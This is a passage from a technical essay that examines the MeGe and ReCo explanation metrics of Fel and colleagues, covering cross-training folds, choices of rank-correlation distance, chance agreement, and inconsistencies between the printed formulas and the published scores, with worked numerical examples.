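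S≠ has its own bias, because models make more errors on images they were not trained on. On CIFAR-10, the networks of Fel and colleagues had an accuracy of about 78% on new images. If they were right on 99% of their training images and made errors independently, about 77% of all distances would go into S= and 23% into S≠. In 97% of the pairs in S≠, the model in error would be the one that was not trained on the image. A large distance in S≠ could therefore result either from the contradictory predictions or from the fact that only one of the models was trained on the image.

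### How much five folds change

With k folds, each model trains on (k − 1)/k of the data, and any two models have (k − 2)/k of the data in common.

| Folds | Each model trains on | Any two models share | Models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 2 |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 5 |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 10 |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 100 |
| 10,000 (one per image) | 99.99% | 99.98% | 10,000 |

Fel and colleagues use five folds in all their experiments. With 10,000 images, each model trains on 8,000, and any two models share 6,000. Going from one model to another therefore means replacing 2,000 training images, whereas the theory concerns removing one.

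Uniform stability allows the loss to change substantially over 2,000 replacements. Each replacement changes the loss by at most 2β, so together they change it by at most 4,000β. If β is 1/8,000, which counts as very stable, the limit is 0.5, half the range of a loss between 0 and 1. The actual change may be far smaller, but uniform stability does not guarantee that.

If two maps agree even though a quarter of the training images differ, the explanation probably doesn't depend on whether the explained image was in the training set. Disagreement is harder to interpret because it may have little to do with the absence of that image. The second training set also lacks 1,999 other images and contains 2,000 new ones.

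Randomness in training is another possible cause of disagreement. Fel and colleagues define the learning algorithm as deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same model. Bousquet and Elisseeff do too, and say this is to keep the notation simple. But neural networks usually start from random weights and process their training images in random order. If each of the k models has its own random seed, the distances between their maps include the effect of the seed. Using one seed for all k models removes only part of this effect, because different training images still lead to different batches and change how training proceeds.

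Pairs in which both models were trained on x would provide a useful control. For an image in fold 1, models 2 to 5 form six such pairs. The training sets in each pair also differ by a quarter, and the seeds may differ too, but both sets contain x. Suppose that, among images that all five models classify correctly, the average distance is 0.42 when one model never saw x and 0.40 when both did. Then leaving out x accounts for only 0.02 of the distance, and the remaining 0.40 comes from the other images, the seeds and the attribution method. The control needs no extra training, because cross-training already produces all the maps.

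Fel and colleagues leave these pairs out because two models that both trained on an image might trivially give it the same explanation, especially if they overfit. This is a good reason not to average them into a measure of representativeness, but comparing the two kinds of pair would show how large that trivial agreement is.

Researchers have studied similar problems for longer in feature selection, where an algorithm chooses a subset of the available features for a model. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) defines stability as robustness to both the sampling of the data and the algorithm's randomness, so it does not need to separate the two. Researchers in that field usually draw many bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the dataset taken with replacement, and compare the features chosen from each. A bootstrap sample contains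 about 63% of the original examples, and two samples share about 40% of the original examples, so this changes the training data even more than five-fold cross-validation does.

Nogueira and colleagues also stress that any stability score only estimates an underlying value, and they derive confidence intervals that narrow as the number of samples grows. The same caution applies to cross-training. A dataset of 10,000 images produces up to 40,000 distances, which makes the average look precise, but all of them come from five trained models. Another five models could give a different average, and the number of images does not indicate how different.

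### The distance between two maps

Cross-training also needs a number for how different two maps are. Fel and colleagues use one minus the absolute value of the Spearman rank correlation. To compute the correlation, rank the pixels of each map by score, and let Dᵢ be the difference between pixel i's two ranks. If there are n pixels and no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣDᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

For example, if two maps rank five pixels as (5, 3, 1, 4, 2) and (4, 3, 1, 5, 2), two of the ranks differ by 1 and the rest are equal. The squared differences sum to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 and the distance is 0.1.

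Fel and colleagues consider ranks natural because an attribution map is, in their view, essentially a ranking of features. They also say that measuring the similarity of explanations is still an open problem. They tested six candidates:

- Spearman distance, as above.
- ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the scores.
- ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
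- Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving its scores around the image.
- The Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which measures how much the highlighted areas overlap.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches.

The first test placed a point of interest in one corner of a blank 32 × 32 image and moved it to another corner in 100 steps. A suitable distance from the starting image should grow as the point moves away. The second test added random noise of increasing strength to an image, with 50 repetitions at each strength. The distance from the noise-free image should grow with the noise. All six candidate distances passed both tests, so the tests don't help in choosing among them.

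Fel and colleagues chose the absolute Spearman correlation mainly to follow earlier work. Among the alternatives, the Dice coefficient was unstable when the highlighted areas were small, the Wasserstein distance took a long time to compute, and SSIM and ℓ₂ varied more between repetitions of the noise test. None of these objections applies to ℓ₁.

A change of scale would have separated the candidates better, because multiplying a map by ten preserves its ranking but can make the ℓ₁ distance very large. Even without a change of scale, ℓ₁ can miss differences in ranking. For example, the maps (5, 4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4, 1) are both at an ℓ₁ distance of 4 from (4, 3, 2, 1), but their Spearman correlations with it are 1 and 0.2, respectively. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) reports that the rank correlations of real maps also varied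 drastically at a fixed ℓ₁ distance, and concludes that ℓ₁ is an unreliable measure of similarity. This supports using ranks, but not using the absolute value.

### Reversed maps and top features

Taking the absolute value makes a ranking and its exact reverse count as identical. In the table below, the first map ranks ten pixels from 1 to 10, and each row compares it with a different second map. The last column shows the share of the top three pixels that the two maps have in common.

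| Second map | ρ | 1 − \|ρ\| | 1 − ρ | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ranks 1–3 unchanged, the other seven reversed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Ranks 1–3 exchanged with ranks 4–6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Entire ranking reversed | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, the pixel that mattered most to one model mattered least to the other, yet Fel and colleagues' distance between the two maps is zero. Neither of their two tests included a reversed map. Using 1 − ρ instead gives reversed maps the largest possible distance.

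Taking the absolute value of the scores is easier to justify than taking the absolute value of the correlation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), one of the works Fel and colleagues cite for their choice, computes Spearman correlations with and without absolute values of the maps. The scores (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have the same absolute values, so each pixel matters equally in both models but in opposite directions, and it is reasonable to ignore the sign. The scores (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) are already positive, so taking their absolute values leaves the correlation at −1. Taking the absolute value of the correlation instead gives 1, as if the maps were identical. Saliency and Grad-CAM maps have no negative scores, so a negative correlation between two maps of either kind cannot result from a mere change of sign.

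Ignoring the signs of attributions can change a conclusion. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights from the output layer downwards, the Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input maps stayed similar to the originals if signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Absolute rank correlations are still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies one to a similar test.

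The two middle rows of the table show a separate problem with the Spearman correlation, with or without the absolute value. It weights every pixel equally, so rearranging seven unimportant pixels produces twice the distance of replacing all three of the most important ones. If the panda's eyes cover 500 of a photograph's 50,176 pixels, the correlation depends almost entirely on how the maps rank the other 99%.

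People who use explanations tend to look at the top features instead. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said the set of top features was the most critical information for them. They typically looked at the top five to ten. For 19 of them, whether a feature counted for or against the prediction was also critical, which is another reason not to discard signs. Krishna and colleagues therefore define feature agreement as the number of features that two explanations share in their top k, divided by k. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) likewise lists top-k overlap and rank correlations as common ways to compare maps when the input changes slightly.

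Top-k overlap ignores the order within the top k and, like a rank correlation, is sensitive to small shifts in fine-grained maps. If both highlighted areas contain k pixels, it equals the Dice coefficient, so it shares the instability that Fel and colleagues observed for small areas. The choice of k also affects the result, partly because larger sets overlap more by chance.

### Noise and agreement by chance

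The distance between two models' attribution maps reflects both the difference between the models and any noise from the attribution method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that the expected size of the SSIM is smallest when the maps are uncorrelated, so a method that produced pure noise would appear to respond strongly to any change in the model. Rank correlations have the same weakness. If two SmoothGrad maps of the same model have a correlation of 0.8 because of their different random draws, the distance is 0.2 before any retraining. Running the method twice on one model would show how much of the measured distance comes from this randomness.

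Chance overlap makes maps look more alike than the models are, which is the opposite of the effect of noise. The feature selection literature has a standard remedy for it. If an algorithm twice picks k features at random from n, the two sets will share k²/n features on average, so their expected overlap is k/n. This is 0.1 when k is a tenth of n and 0.5 when k is half of n. Nogueira and colleagues show that the Dice coefficient rises in this way for an algorithm that chooses at random, so the algorithm appears more stable merely because it selects more features.

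Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed correcting the overlap for chance. If two sets of k features have r in common, the corrected value is

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n).

The corrected overlap is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. If two maps of 50,176 pixels share 60% of their top 5,000 pixels, about 498 shared pixels would be expected by chance, and the corrected overlap is 0.56. If the maps instead share 60% of their top 25,088 pixels, half the image, the corrected overlap is only 0.20.

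Nogueira and colleagues extended the correction to sets of different sizes. They also list five properties a stability measure should have. It should be defined for every collection of feature sets, fall strictly as the selection becomes more variable, have fixed bounds, reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and have a constant expected value when features are selected at random. None of the 15 existing measures they examined had all five.

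The properties were meant for sets of features, but they are also useful for checking the absolute Spearman correlation as a similarity measure. The absolute correlation has fixed bounds, 0 and 1. It is undefined if a map is constant, which can happen with Grad-CAM because the method sets negative totals to zero. As two rankings diverge, it falls until ρ reaches zero and then rises again, and it reaches its maximum for reversed rankings as well as identical ones.

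Its expected value under random ranking is not constant either. The ordinary Spearman correlation averages zero for random rankings, whatever the number of features, as Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown show in *On the Use of Spearman's Rho*. Taking the absolute value turns negative correlations positive, so the average is above zero and depends on the number of features. With three features, the six possible rankings have correlations of 1, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −1 with a given ranking. Their average is 0, but the average of their absolute values is 0.67. For 49 features the average absolute value is about 0.12, and for 50,176 about 0.004.

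The bias would therefore be negligible for a full-sized photograph if its pixels' ranks were unrelated to one another. A Grad-CAM map of an ImageNet photograph has only 49 underlying values, so its chance level is closer to 0.12. It may be higher, because neighbouring cells tend to have similar scores. Two maps may also agree because the object is usually near the centre of the photograph, or because both methods multiply by the same input. Fel and colleagues include random maps as a control, but those lack the smoothness and central bias of real maps. A stricter baseline would be the average correlation between one model's map for an image and another model's map for an unrelated image, computed separately for each attribution method.

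## Representativeness: does an explanation survive when its image is left out of training?

The definition of representativeness comes from *Representativity & Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Fel and Vigouroux, 2020), the first version of Fel and colleagues' paper. It covers both how well explanations generalise and how far they are "representative of the model". The final version renames the property generalizability but still combines these two ideas.

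An explanation can be general without being true to the model, a property close to fidelity, and the reverse is also possible. If a network recognises one photograph by its watermark, a map that highlights the watermark is true to the model but not general. A drawing of the photograph's edges stays the same after any retraining because it is made without running a network, but it is not true to any model.

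The formal condition covers only generality. For an image x that model i never saw in training and model j did, Fel and Vigouroux require that

fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) ⟹ φᵢ(x) = φⱼ(x).

In words, if the two models make the same prediction, they should have the same map. Two separately trained networks almost never have exactly the same map, so MeGe, short for mean generalizability, uses the average distance instead:

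MeGe = 1 / (1 + mean distance over S=).

Here S= is the set of distances from cross-training for which both models classify the image correctly.

### A worked score

Suppose cross-training with five folds produces the following distances for three photographs of pandas.

| Photograph | Models that classify it correctly | Distances in S= | Distances in S≠ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 | None |
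| 2 | All five | 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 | None |
| 3 | Two of the four that trained on it | None | 0.40, 0.70 |

The eight distances in S= add up to 2.55, so their mean is 0.319 and MeGe is 1/1.319 = 0.758.

Photograph 3 has no effect on the score. The model trained without it misclassifies it, so none of its four pairs can enter S=. If the two distances in S≠ also counted, the mean would be 0.365 and MeGe would be 0.733.

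MeGe can rise when the models get worse. Suppose a weaker learning algorithm produces the same maps, but all five of its models misclassify photograph 2. The four distances for that photograph disappear, leaving only those for photograph 1, and MeGe rises to 0.851. This is one reason to compare MeGe only between learning algorithms of similar accuracy, and preferably on images that all the models classify correctly.

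### The published scores and the printed formula

Fel and colleagues' distance, one minus the absolute Spearman correlation, lies between 0 and 1. MeGe therefore ranges from 0.5, when every distance is 1, to 1, when every pair of maps has the same ranking. Unrelated maps score slightly above 0.5 because of chance correlations. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, the absolute correlation between two random rankings averages about 0.025, which gives a MeGe of 0.51.

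The formula also shrinks the differences between bad explanations. Raising the mean distance from 0 to 0.1 lowers MeGe by 0.09, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers MeGe by only 0.03.

Fel and colleagues report these scores for normally trained ResNet-18 networks on three datasets. EuroSAT contains satellite images, and Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | Fashion-MNIST |
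|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Saliency | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Nine of the 21 scores are below 0.5, as are two of the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet (0.40 for Saliency and 0.36 for SmoothGrad). The lowest score in the table, 0.30, would require a mean distance of 1/0.30 − 1 = 2.33, more than twice the maximum possible distance. The scores below 0.5 therefore cannot have been computed using both the formula and the distance as printed.

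Using the signed correlation would not resolve the conflict. The distance 1 − ρ can be as large as 2, so MeGe could fall only to 0.33, which is still above 0.30. A score of 0.40 would require an average correlation of −0.5, which is implausible because networks that share most of their training data would tend to reverse each other's rankings.

Fel and colleagues' control with random maps leads to the same conclusion. They report that every attribution method they tested did better than random maps. On CIFAR-10, Saliency scored 0.45 and SmoothGrad 0.46, so the random maps must have scored below 0.45. That is impossible under the printed formula, by which random maps should score 0.51.

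Two simple explanations could account for the numbers. The distance may be as printed, but the score may be a different function of it, such as one minus the mean distance. Random maps would then score close to 0, and every number in the table would be possible. Alternatively, the score formula may be as printed, but the distance may have no upper limit. The form 1/(1 + d) would suit such a distance because it converts any value from zero to infinity into a score between 1 and 0.

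Xplique, the explainability library released by DEEL, could show which is right. DEEL is the research project in which Fel and colleagues did this work. The metrics page of the library's API documentation lists MeGe as available but gives no formula, so it does not settle the question. The page adds a notice that documentation "should be added soon", which DEEL had already published for an earlier version of the library.

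If the scores are some other decreasing function of the same mean distance, the order of the methods within each dataset and the direction of any change when the models change are still valid, but the sizes of the differences are not reliable. For example, a reader can't tell from the table whether Grad-CAM++'s maps on CIFAR-10 are twice as close to each other as Grad-CAM's.

If the distance was different, even the ranking of the methods is uncertain. An ℓ₁ distance grows with the scale of the maps, so a method with small scores would appear more representative than one with large scores.

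### High scores without a general strategy

The edge drawing gets a perfect MeGe of 1 under either explanation, because every model has the same map for a given image and so every distance is zero. This remains true even if the models have learned nothing general, as long as some pairs classify an image correctly. A map that always highlights the centre of the image would also score 1. A high MeGe is therefore evidence of a general strategy only if the maps are also faithful.

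With the absolute correlation, even faithful maps can get a perfect score when the models use different strategies. Models A and B in the section on fidelity both predict "panda", but their maps rank the features in exactly opposite orders. The rank correlation is −1, and its absolute value is 1, so the distance is zero and MeGe is 1.

A subtler problem affects methods that multiply by the input. On Fashion-MNIST, Gradient × Input scores 0.90 and Saliency 0.30, although both use the same gradients from the same networks. The images show a piece of clothing on a black background. Gradient × Input always assigns zero to the background, so all the models agree that it ranks last.

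One can calculate how much agreement this produces. Suppose a share p of the pixels is black and two models rank the remaining pixels in completely unrelated orders. All the black pixels tie for last place, and the usual treatment of ties gives each of them the average of the ranks they occupy. For a large image, the Spearman correlation between the two maps is then

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

| Share of black pixels | Correlation between unrelated models | MeGe by the printed formula |
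|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 75% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A picture that is a little more than half black is enough for a score of 0.90, even if the two models have nothing in common. Results on the other datasets are consistent with this. EuroSAT's satellite images have no black background, and Gradient × Input and Saliency both score 0.41 on them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whose photographs have some dark areas, Gradient × Input scores 0.10 higher than Saliency.

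Fel and colleagues give the same warning for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, attributing the better scores to "the dominance of input in the element-wise product". But the calculation assumes that no scores are negative, and their formula for Integrated Gradients allows negative scores. With negative scores, black pixels would rank in the middle, between the negative and positive scores, and two unrelated models would have a correlation near zero. Yet Integrated Gradients scores 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST, so either the signs were dropped before the ranking or its maps agree for some other reason.

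A simple remedy would be to rank only the pixels that are not black. Another would be to compute MeGe for untrained networks on the same images and report how far the trained networks' scores exceed theirs.

Coarse maps have a smaller advantage of the same kind. Grad-CAM's maps on ImageNet have only 49 values, so their chance correlation is about 0.12. Under the printed formula, this raises MeGe from 0.50 to 0.53. If the published scores are average correlations, it raises the chance level from almost 0 to 0.12.

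Shared smoothness and a shared focus on the centre can add far more. Suppose two models each have a map of five cells in a row, ranked (2, 4, 5, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 5, 4, 2). The first map leans left and the second leans right, perhaps because the models use different parts of the animal. But both maps peak in the centre, and their correlation is 0.8.

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ have the two highest scores on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, and their coarse maps may explain part of this lead. Coarseness cannot explain all of it, because RISE also produces soft blobs and has the lowest score on EuroSAT. Noise from RISE's random masks may cancel the advantage of coarseness. On ImageNet, where RISE used four times as many masks, it scored 0.66.

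Noise can also hide a general strategy. If two networks recognise pandas by the eyes but their gradients differ in fine detail, MeGe will be low for Saliency. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a strategy is specific to one image, at least for methods with grainy maps.

### Explanation, method or training procedure

It is unclear whether a MeGe score measures the model, its explanations or the attribution method. Fel and Vigouroux describe MeGe as measuring "the ability of a model to derive general rules from its explanations", which makes it a property of the model. The final version presents MeGe and ReCo, its counterpart for consistency, as measures "dedicated to explanations and not to methods". It then recommends both as criteria for choosing an attribution method, and also uses them to compare ordinary networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change faster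 than their input.

Computing MeGe requires a learning algorithm, a dataset, an attribution method and a distance. Changing any of these can change the score, so the score describes the combination rather than a single model or explanation.

One can still use it to compare two learning algorithms, with the dataset, attribution method and distance fixed. This is the safest use, because the black background and the coarseness of the maps then affect both algorithms in much the same way. Comparing attribution methods on the same networks is riskier, because those effects differ between methods.

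Comparing scores across datasets is even riskier. All seven methods score higher on CIFAR-10 than on EuroSAT, even though the EuroSAT networks classified about 95% of new images correctly and the CIFAR-10 networks only 78%. If MeGe measured how well the networks' strategies generalise, one would expect higher scores on EuroSAT. EuroSAT also has fewer, larger images, and either difference could make the maps less similar without making the strategies less general.

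The ranking of the methods also depends on the dataset. Integrated Gradients shares first place on Fashion-MNIST and is second to last on EuroSAT. Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between the two datasets' scores is −0.05, so the order on one barely predicts the order on the other. Without the two methods that multiply by the input, the correlation rises to 0.67. The correlation is 0.38 between CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, and 0.58 between CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. These figures depend only on the order of the scores, so they would be the same for any decreasing function of the mean distance.

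Fel and colleagues also observe that the ranking changes with the predictor, and they conclude that users must choose a method for their particular model and dataset. They still recommend Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE overall, based on fidelity and consistency as well as MeGe. The MeGe scores alone support Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ better than RISE.

To judge whether a particular explanation is representative, a user needs a score for that image. In the worked example, MeGe is 0.851 for photograph 1 alone and 0.684 for photograph 2, so the explanations for photograph 1 depend less on the training data. Photograph 3 has no score, although its explanation may need checking most.

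If the user's model was trained on all the data, it is not one of the five models compared in cross-training. Agreement among those five suggests that the user's model would produce a similar map, but checking this would require including it in the comparison.

Xplique's design reflects how unusual these requirements are. DEEL divides most of the library's metrics into those that need only finished attribution maps, such as μ-Fidelity, and those that also need the attribution method, such as a test of input stability. Both kinds take one trained model as input. MeGe needs a way to train new models, and the documentation lists it separately, under other metrics.

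### Predicting the map from the image

MeGe keeps the image fixed because a panda's eyes are in different places in different photographs. Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, handles the varying positions by training a second network to predict the attribution map from the image. If the classifier uses similar features for similar images, and the attribution method shows this, the second network should be able to predict the maps of new images, highlighting the eyes wherever they are.

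The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input to a short code and builds an output from that code. Tan first chooses an architecture that can reproduce the original images almost perfectly, so that a failure to predict the maps is unlikely to be because the network is too small. He then trains a separate autoencoder for each attribution method and tests it on images it has not seen.

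The first part of the score, distribution learnability, averages three measures of similarity between the predicted and real maps: the Pearson correlation, the Spearman correlation, and the overlap between their top 25% of pixels. For random maps, the expected correlations are zero and the expected overlap is 0.25, so the chance level is about 0.08.

Tan tried this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the attribution method LIME. LIME hides random groups of pixels and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. Its explanations are known to be poor when it uses few random samples.

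| Random samples per LIME explanation | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution learnability | 0.103 | 0.341 | 0.425 | 0.498 | 0.553 |

The score rises with the number of samples, as it should. But more samples mainly make LIME less random, so the experiment shows that the score detects noise. It doesn't show whether the score detects a strategy that applies to only a few images, because it used the same classifier throughout.

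Tan points out that a method that returned the same map for every image would be very easy to learn, and so adds a second part to the score, variance proximity. It measures how much more similar the predicted maps are within a class than between classes, using both pixel rankings and the autoencoder's codes. The final score is the product of the two parts. Identical maps are equally similar within and between classes, so a method that produces them scores zero.

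The edge drawing would probably still do well. An autoencoder can learn to find edges, and the edges of two sevens are more alike than those of a seven and a zero. Tan's method assumes that good explanations share statistical properties with the original images, which favours maps that copy the image. MeGe has the same weakness, although the two measures otherwise test different things.

Tan finds that SmoothGrad significantly improves generalizability, but in Fel and colleagues' experiments, its MeGe was only 0.01 higher than Saliency's on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, 0.06 higher on Fashion-MNIST and 0.04 lower on ImageNet. One possible reason is that averaging removes noise that can't be predicted from the image, which helps when the classifier is fixed but doesn't make two separately trained classifiers use the same pixels.

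### Counting the images that an explanation covers

The older surveys define representativeness as the number of instances an explanation covers. This definition fails for attribution maps but works for explanations made of concepts. For example, "the network uses the harbour" can apply to many photographs of ships, wherever the harbour is in the picture.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) computes two kinds of explanation from a fixed vocabulary of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For one group of ship photographs, the concept "harbour" was enough to preserve the prediction, and for another group, erasing "bay"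 and "countryside" together changed it.

To erase a concept, they first find it inside the network. They use CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, and average the representations of several captions that mention the concept. They then learn a linear map between CLIP's space and the classifier's internal representation. After removing the concept from an image's representation, they rerun the last part of the classifier and check whether the prediction changes.

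Checking that two concepts out of 20 are enough to preserve a prediction would normally take 2¹⁸ runs, or about 262,000, because each of the other 18 can be present or absent. Canizales and colleagues reduce this to one run by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. They report evidence for this assumption.

They then count how often each explanation occurs among images with the same behaviour, such as all correctly classified ships. On two image datasets, one of them EuroSAT, a few short explanations covered a large majority of the images. Their measure of generality, Generalizability@K, is the overlap between the most frequent explanations in two halves of a dataset.

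This is closer than MeGe to the original definition, and an edge drawing could not pass as an explanation because every explanation depends on how the classifier responds to an erasure. But the result also depends on which concepts are in the vocabulary. If a network recognises some photographs by a watermark and "watermark" is not in the vocabulary, no explanation can include it. Erasing one concept can also change the strength of others, as Canizales and colleagues acknowledge, so a frequent explanation may partly reflect a related concept.

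The explanations for both halves also come from the same trained network. If that network recognises ships by harbours, "harbour" can be the most frequent explanation in both halves, and the overlap will be high. A second network, trained on slightly different photographs, might use the shape of the hull instead. That difference could affect MeGe, which measures the distance between the two networks' maps, but it would not change Generalizability@K.

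## Consistency: do different predictions come with different explanations?

Pairs of models that agree on an image provide evidence about representativeness, and pairs that contradict each other provide evidence about consistency. Fel and colleagues write the condition for consistency as

fᵢ(x) ≠ fⱼ(x) ⟹ φᵢ(x) ≠ φⱼ(x).

Equivalently, if two models have the same map for an image, they should give it the same label.

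### The argument from non-contradiction

Fel and colleagues base this condition on the law of non-contradiction in logic. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A statement and its negation cannot both be true.
2. Two models that give an image different labels make statements about it that cannot both be true.
3. The same explanation cannot account for two opposite predictions.
4. A model's attribution map is the explanation of its prediction.
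5. Therefore, models that contradict each other on an image should have different maps for it.

The second premise holds only if each image has a single correct label. Either label could be correct for a photograph of a dog with a ball. Even where the first two premises hold, they show only that at least one of the models is wrong. They imply nothing about the maps, because each map is a claim about its own model, and both models could have responded to the head.

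The conclusion therefore depends on the third and fourth premises. The third is plausible if an explanation is complete. If an explanation lists everything about the image and the model that led to the answer "husky", any other model that fits the same description must also answer "husky". But the fourth premise fails because an attribution map is far from complete. It shows where the evidence is but not how the model uses it.

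For example, suppose two models classify a photograph of a dog in front of snow and trees. The features h, s and t stand for the dog's head, the snow and the trees, and each equals 1. The first model has a husky logit of 4h + s = 5 and a wolf logit of h + 2t = 3, so it predicts "husky". The second model is the same network with its two outputs swapped, so it predicts "wolf". The table shows their signed Gradient × Input maps for three choices of which output to explain.

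| Output explained | First model (head, snow, trees) | Second model | 1 − \|ρ\| | 1 − ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's own predicted class | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Husky, for both models | (4, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Husky logit minus wolf logit | (3, 1, −2) | (−3, −1, 2) | 0 | 2 |

In the first row, both models depend mainly on the head, and their maps are identical even though their answers are opposite. The maps are perfectly faithful, since each score equals the drop in the logit when that feature is removed. Any attribution method that depends only on the logit would produce the same result. Although nothing is wrong with either map, these explanations do not meet the definition of consistency.

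When discussing representativeness, Fel and colleagues concede that the same pixel locations can drive two decisions through different visual features. Similar maps are therefore weak evidence of a shared strategy, and they are not necessarily a fault when they come from contradictory models.

Photographs near the boundary between two classes cause another problem. If a model has logits of 5.01 for husky and 5.00 for wolf, a tiny change in training could reverse the order and leave the husky map almost unchanged. Representativeness is higher when maps change little after retraining, but consistency would require this map to change because the prediction did.

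The requirement still makes practical sense, because a user who sees the same map next to "husky" and next to "wolf" cannot learn from it why the models disagree. Consistency is therefore better understood as a test of how much a user can learn from a map about a decision than as a test of logical coherence. A map that fails the test may be true but too incomplete to explain the disagreement.

### Which class the map explains

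When two models agree, the obvious class to explain is the one they both predict, but when they disagree, someone has to choose, and the table shows how much that choice matters. Fel and colleagues write a map as a function of the model and the image, with no symbol for the class, so their notation doesn't specify which class to explain. DEEL's library Xplique requires users to specify a target, such as a particular class, when they request an explanation.

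The non-contradiction argument requires explaining each model's own predicted class. If a model answered "wolf", a map of its husky logit shows what counted towards husky, so it does not account for the answer. But explaining the predicted class introduces a bias, because the maps in an agreeing pair always explain the same class, while those in a contradictory pair always explain different classes. The maps in a contradictory pair can differ for that reason alone, even if the two models are nearly identical.

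A simple control would be to compute the husky map and the wolf map of a single model for the same photograph. If these maps are typically 0.3 apart, the maps of two contradictory models may also be 0.3 apart without the models using different strategies. Xplique includes a similar test, which DEEL describes as checking whether explanations change when the target class is randomised. An attribution method that does well on this test has an advantage on consistency.

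Explaining one fixed class for both models, such as the correct one, removes this bias, but it also leaves the reason for the wrong answer out of the comparison.

The third option is to explain the difference between two logits. DEEL's documentation for the library draws a related distinction between explaining a logit, which explains the class, and explaining a softmax probability, which explains "why this class rather than another". The difference between the husky and wolf logits has opposite signs for the two swapped models, so the maps show the contradiction clearly. But the distance that Fel and colleagues use is zero for exactly reversed maps. Saliency would hide the contradiction even with a signed correlation, because it discards the sign of each derivative.

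### The ReCo formula

ReCo, short for relative consistency, does not test the condition directly, because two real maps are almost never exactly equal. Fel and colleagues instead look for a threshold γ that separates the distances between agreeing models, S=, from the distances between contradictory models, S≠. They define

"TPR"(γ) = distances in S= that are at most γ ÷ all distances that are at most γ

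"TNR"(γ) = distances in S≠ that are above γ ÷ all distances above γ

ReCo = the maximum of "TPR"(γ) + "TNR"(γ) − 1 over all thresholds γ in the data.

A score of 1 means that every agreeing pair is closer than every contradictory pair. Comparing the two sets makes ReCo stricter than the original condition, which is an improvement because random noise satisfies that condition. Noise would give equally large distances in both sets, so no threshold would separate them. However, ReCo also penalises agreeing models that use different strategies. For example, agreeing pairs might be 0.5 apart because one model uses the eyes and the other the ears, while contradictory pairs are 0.3 apart. ReCo then counts the separation as being in the wrong direction, even though all the contradictory models have different maps.

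TPR and TNR normally stand for true positive rate and true negative rate. Here the positives are agreeing pairs, so the true positive rate would be the number of agreeing pairs with a distance of at most γ, divided by the size of S=. The printed formula instead divides by the number of distances on one side of the threshold. In medical testing, the corresponding quantities are called predictive values, which give the share of positive results that are correct rather than the share of sick people whom the test detects.

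In the worked example for MeGe, the eight agreeing distances are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60, and the two contradictory ones are 0.40 and 0.70.

| Threshold | Printed "TPR" | Printed "TNR" | Printed score | Standard TPR | Standard TNR | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5/5 | 2/5 | 0.400 | 5/8 | 2/2 | **0.625** |
| 0.60 | 8/9 | 1/1 | **0.889** | 8/8 | 1/2 | 0.500 |

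The bold scores are the maxima over all thresholds. The printed formula gives a ReCo of 0.889, and the standard rates give 0.625. Fel and colleagues call their measure the "maximal balanced accuracy", which fits the standard score but not the printed one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two standard rates and equals 0.5 at chance. Adding the rates and subtracting 1 rescales it to 0 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

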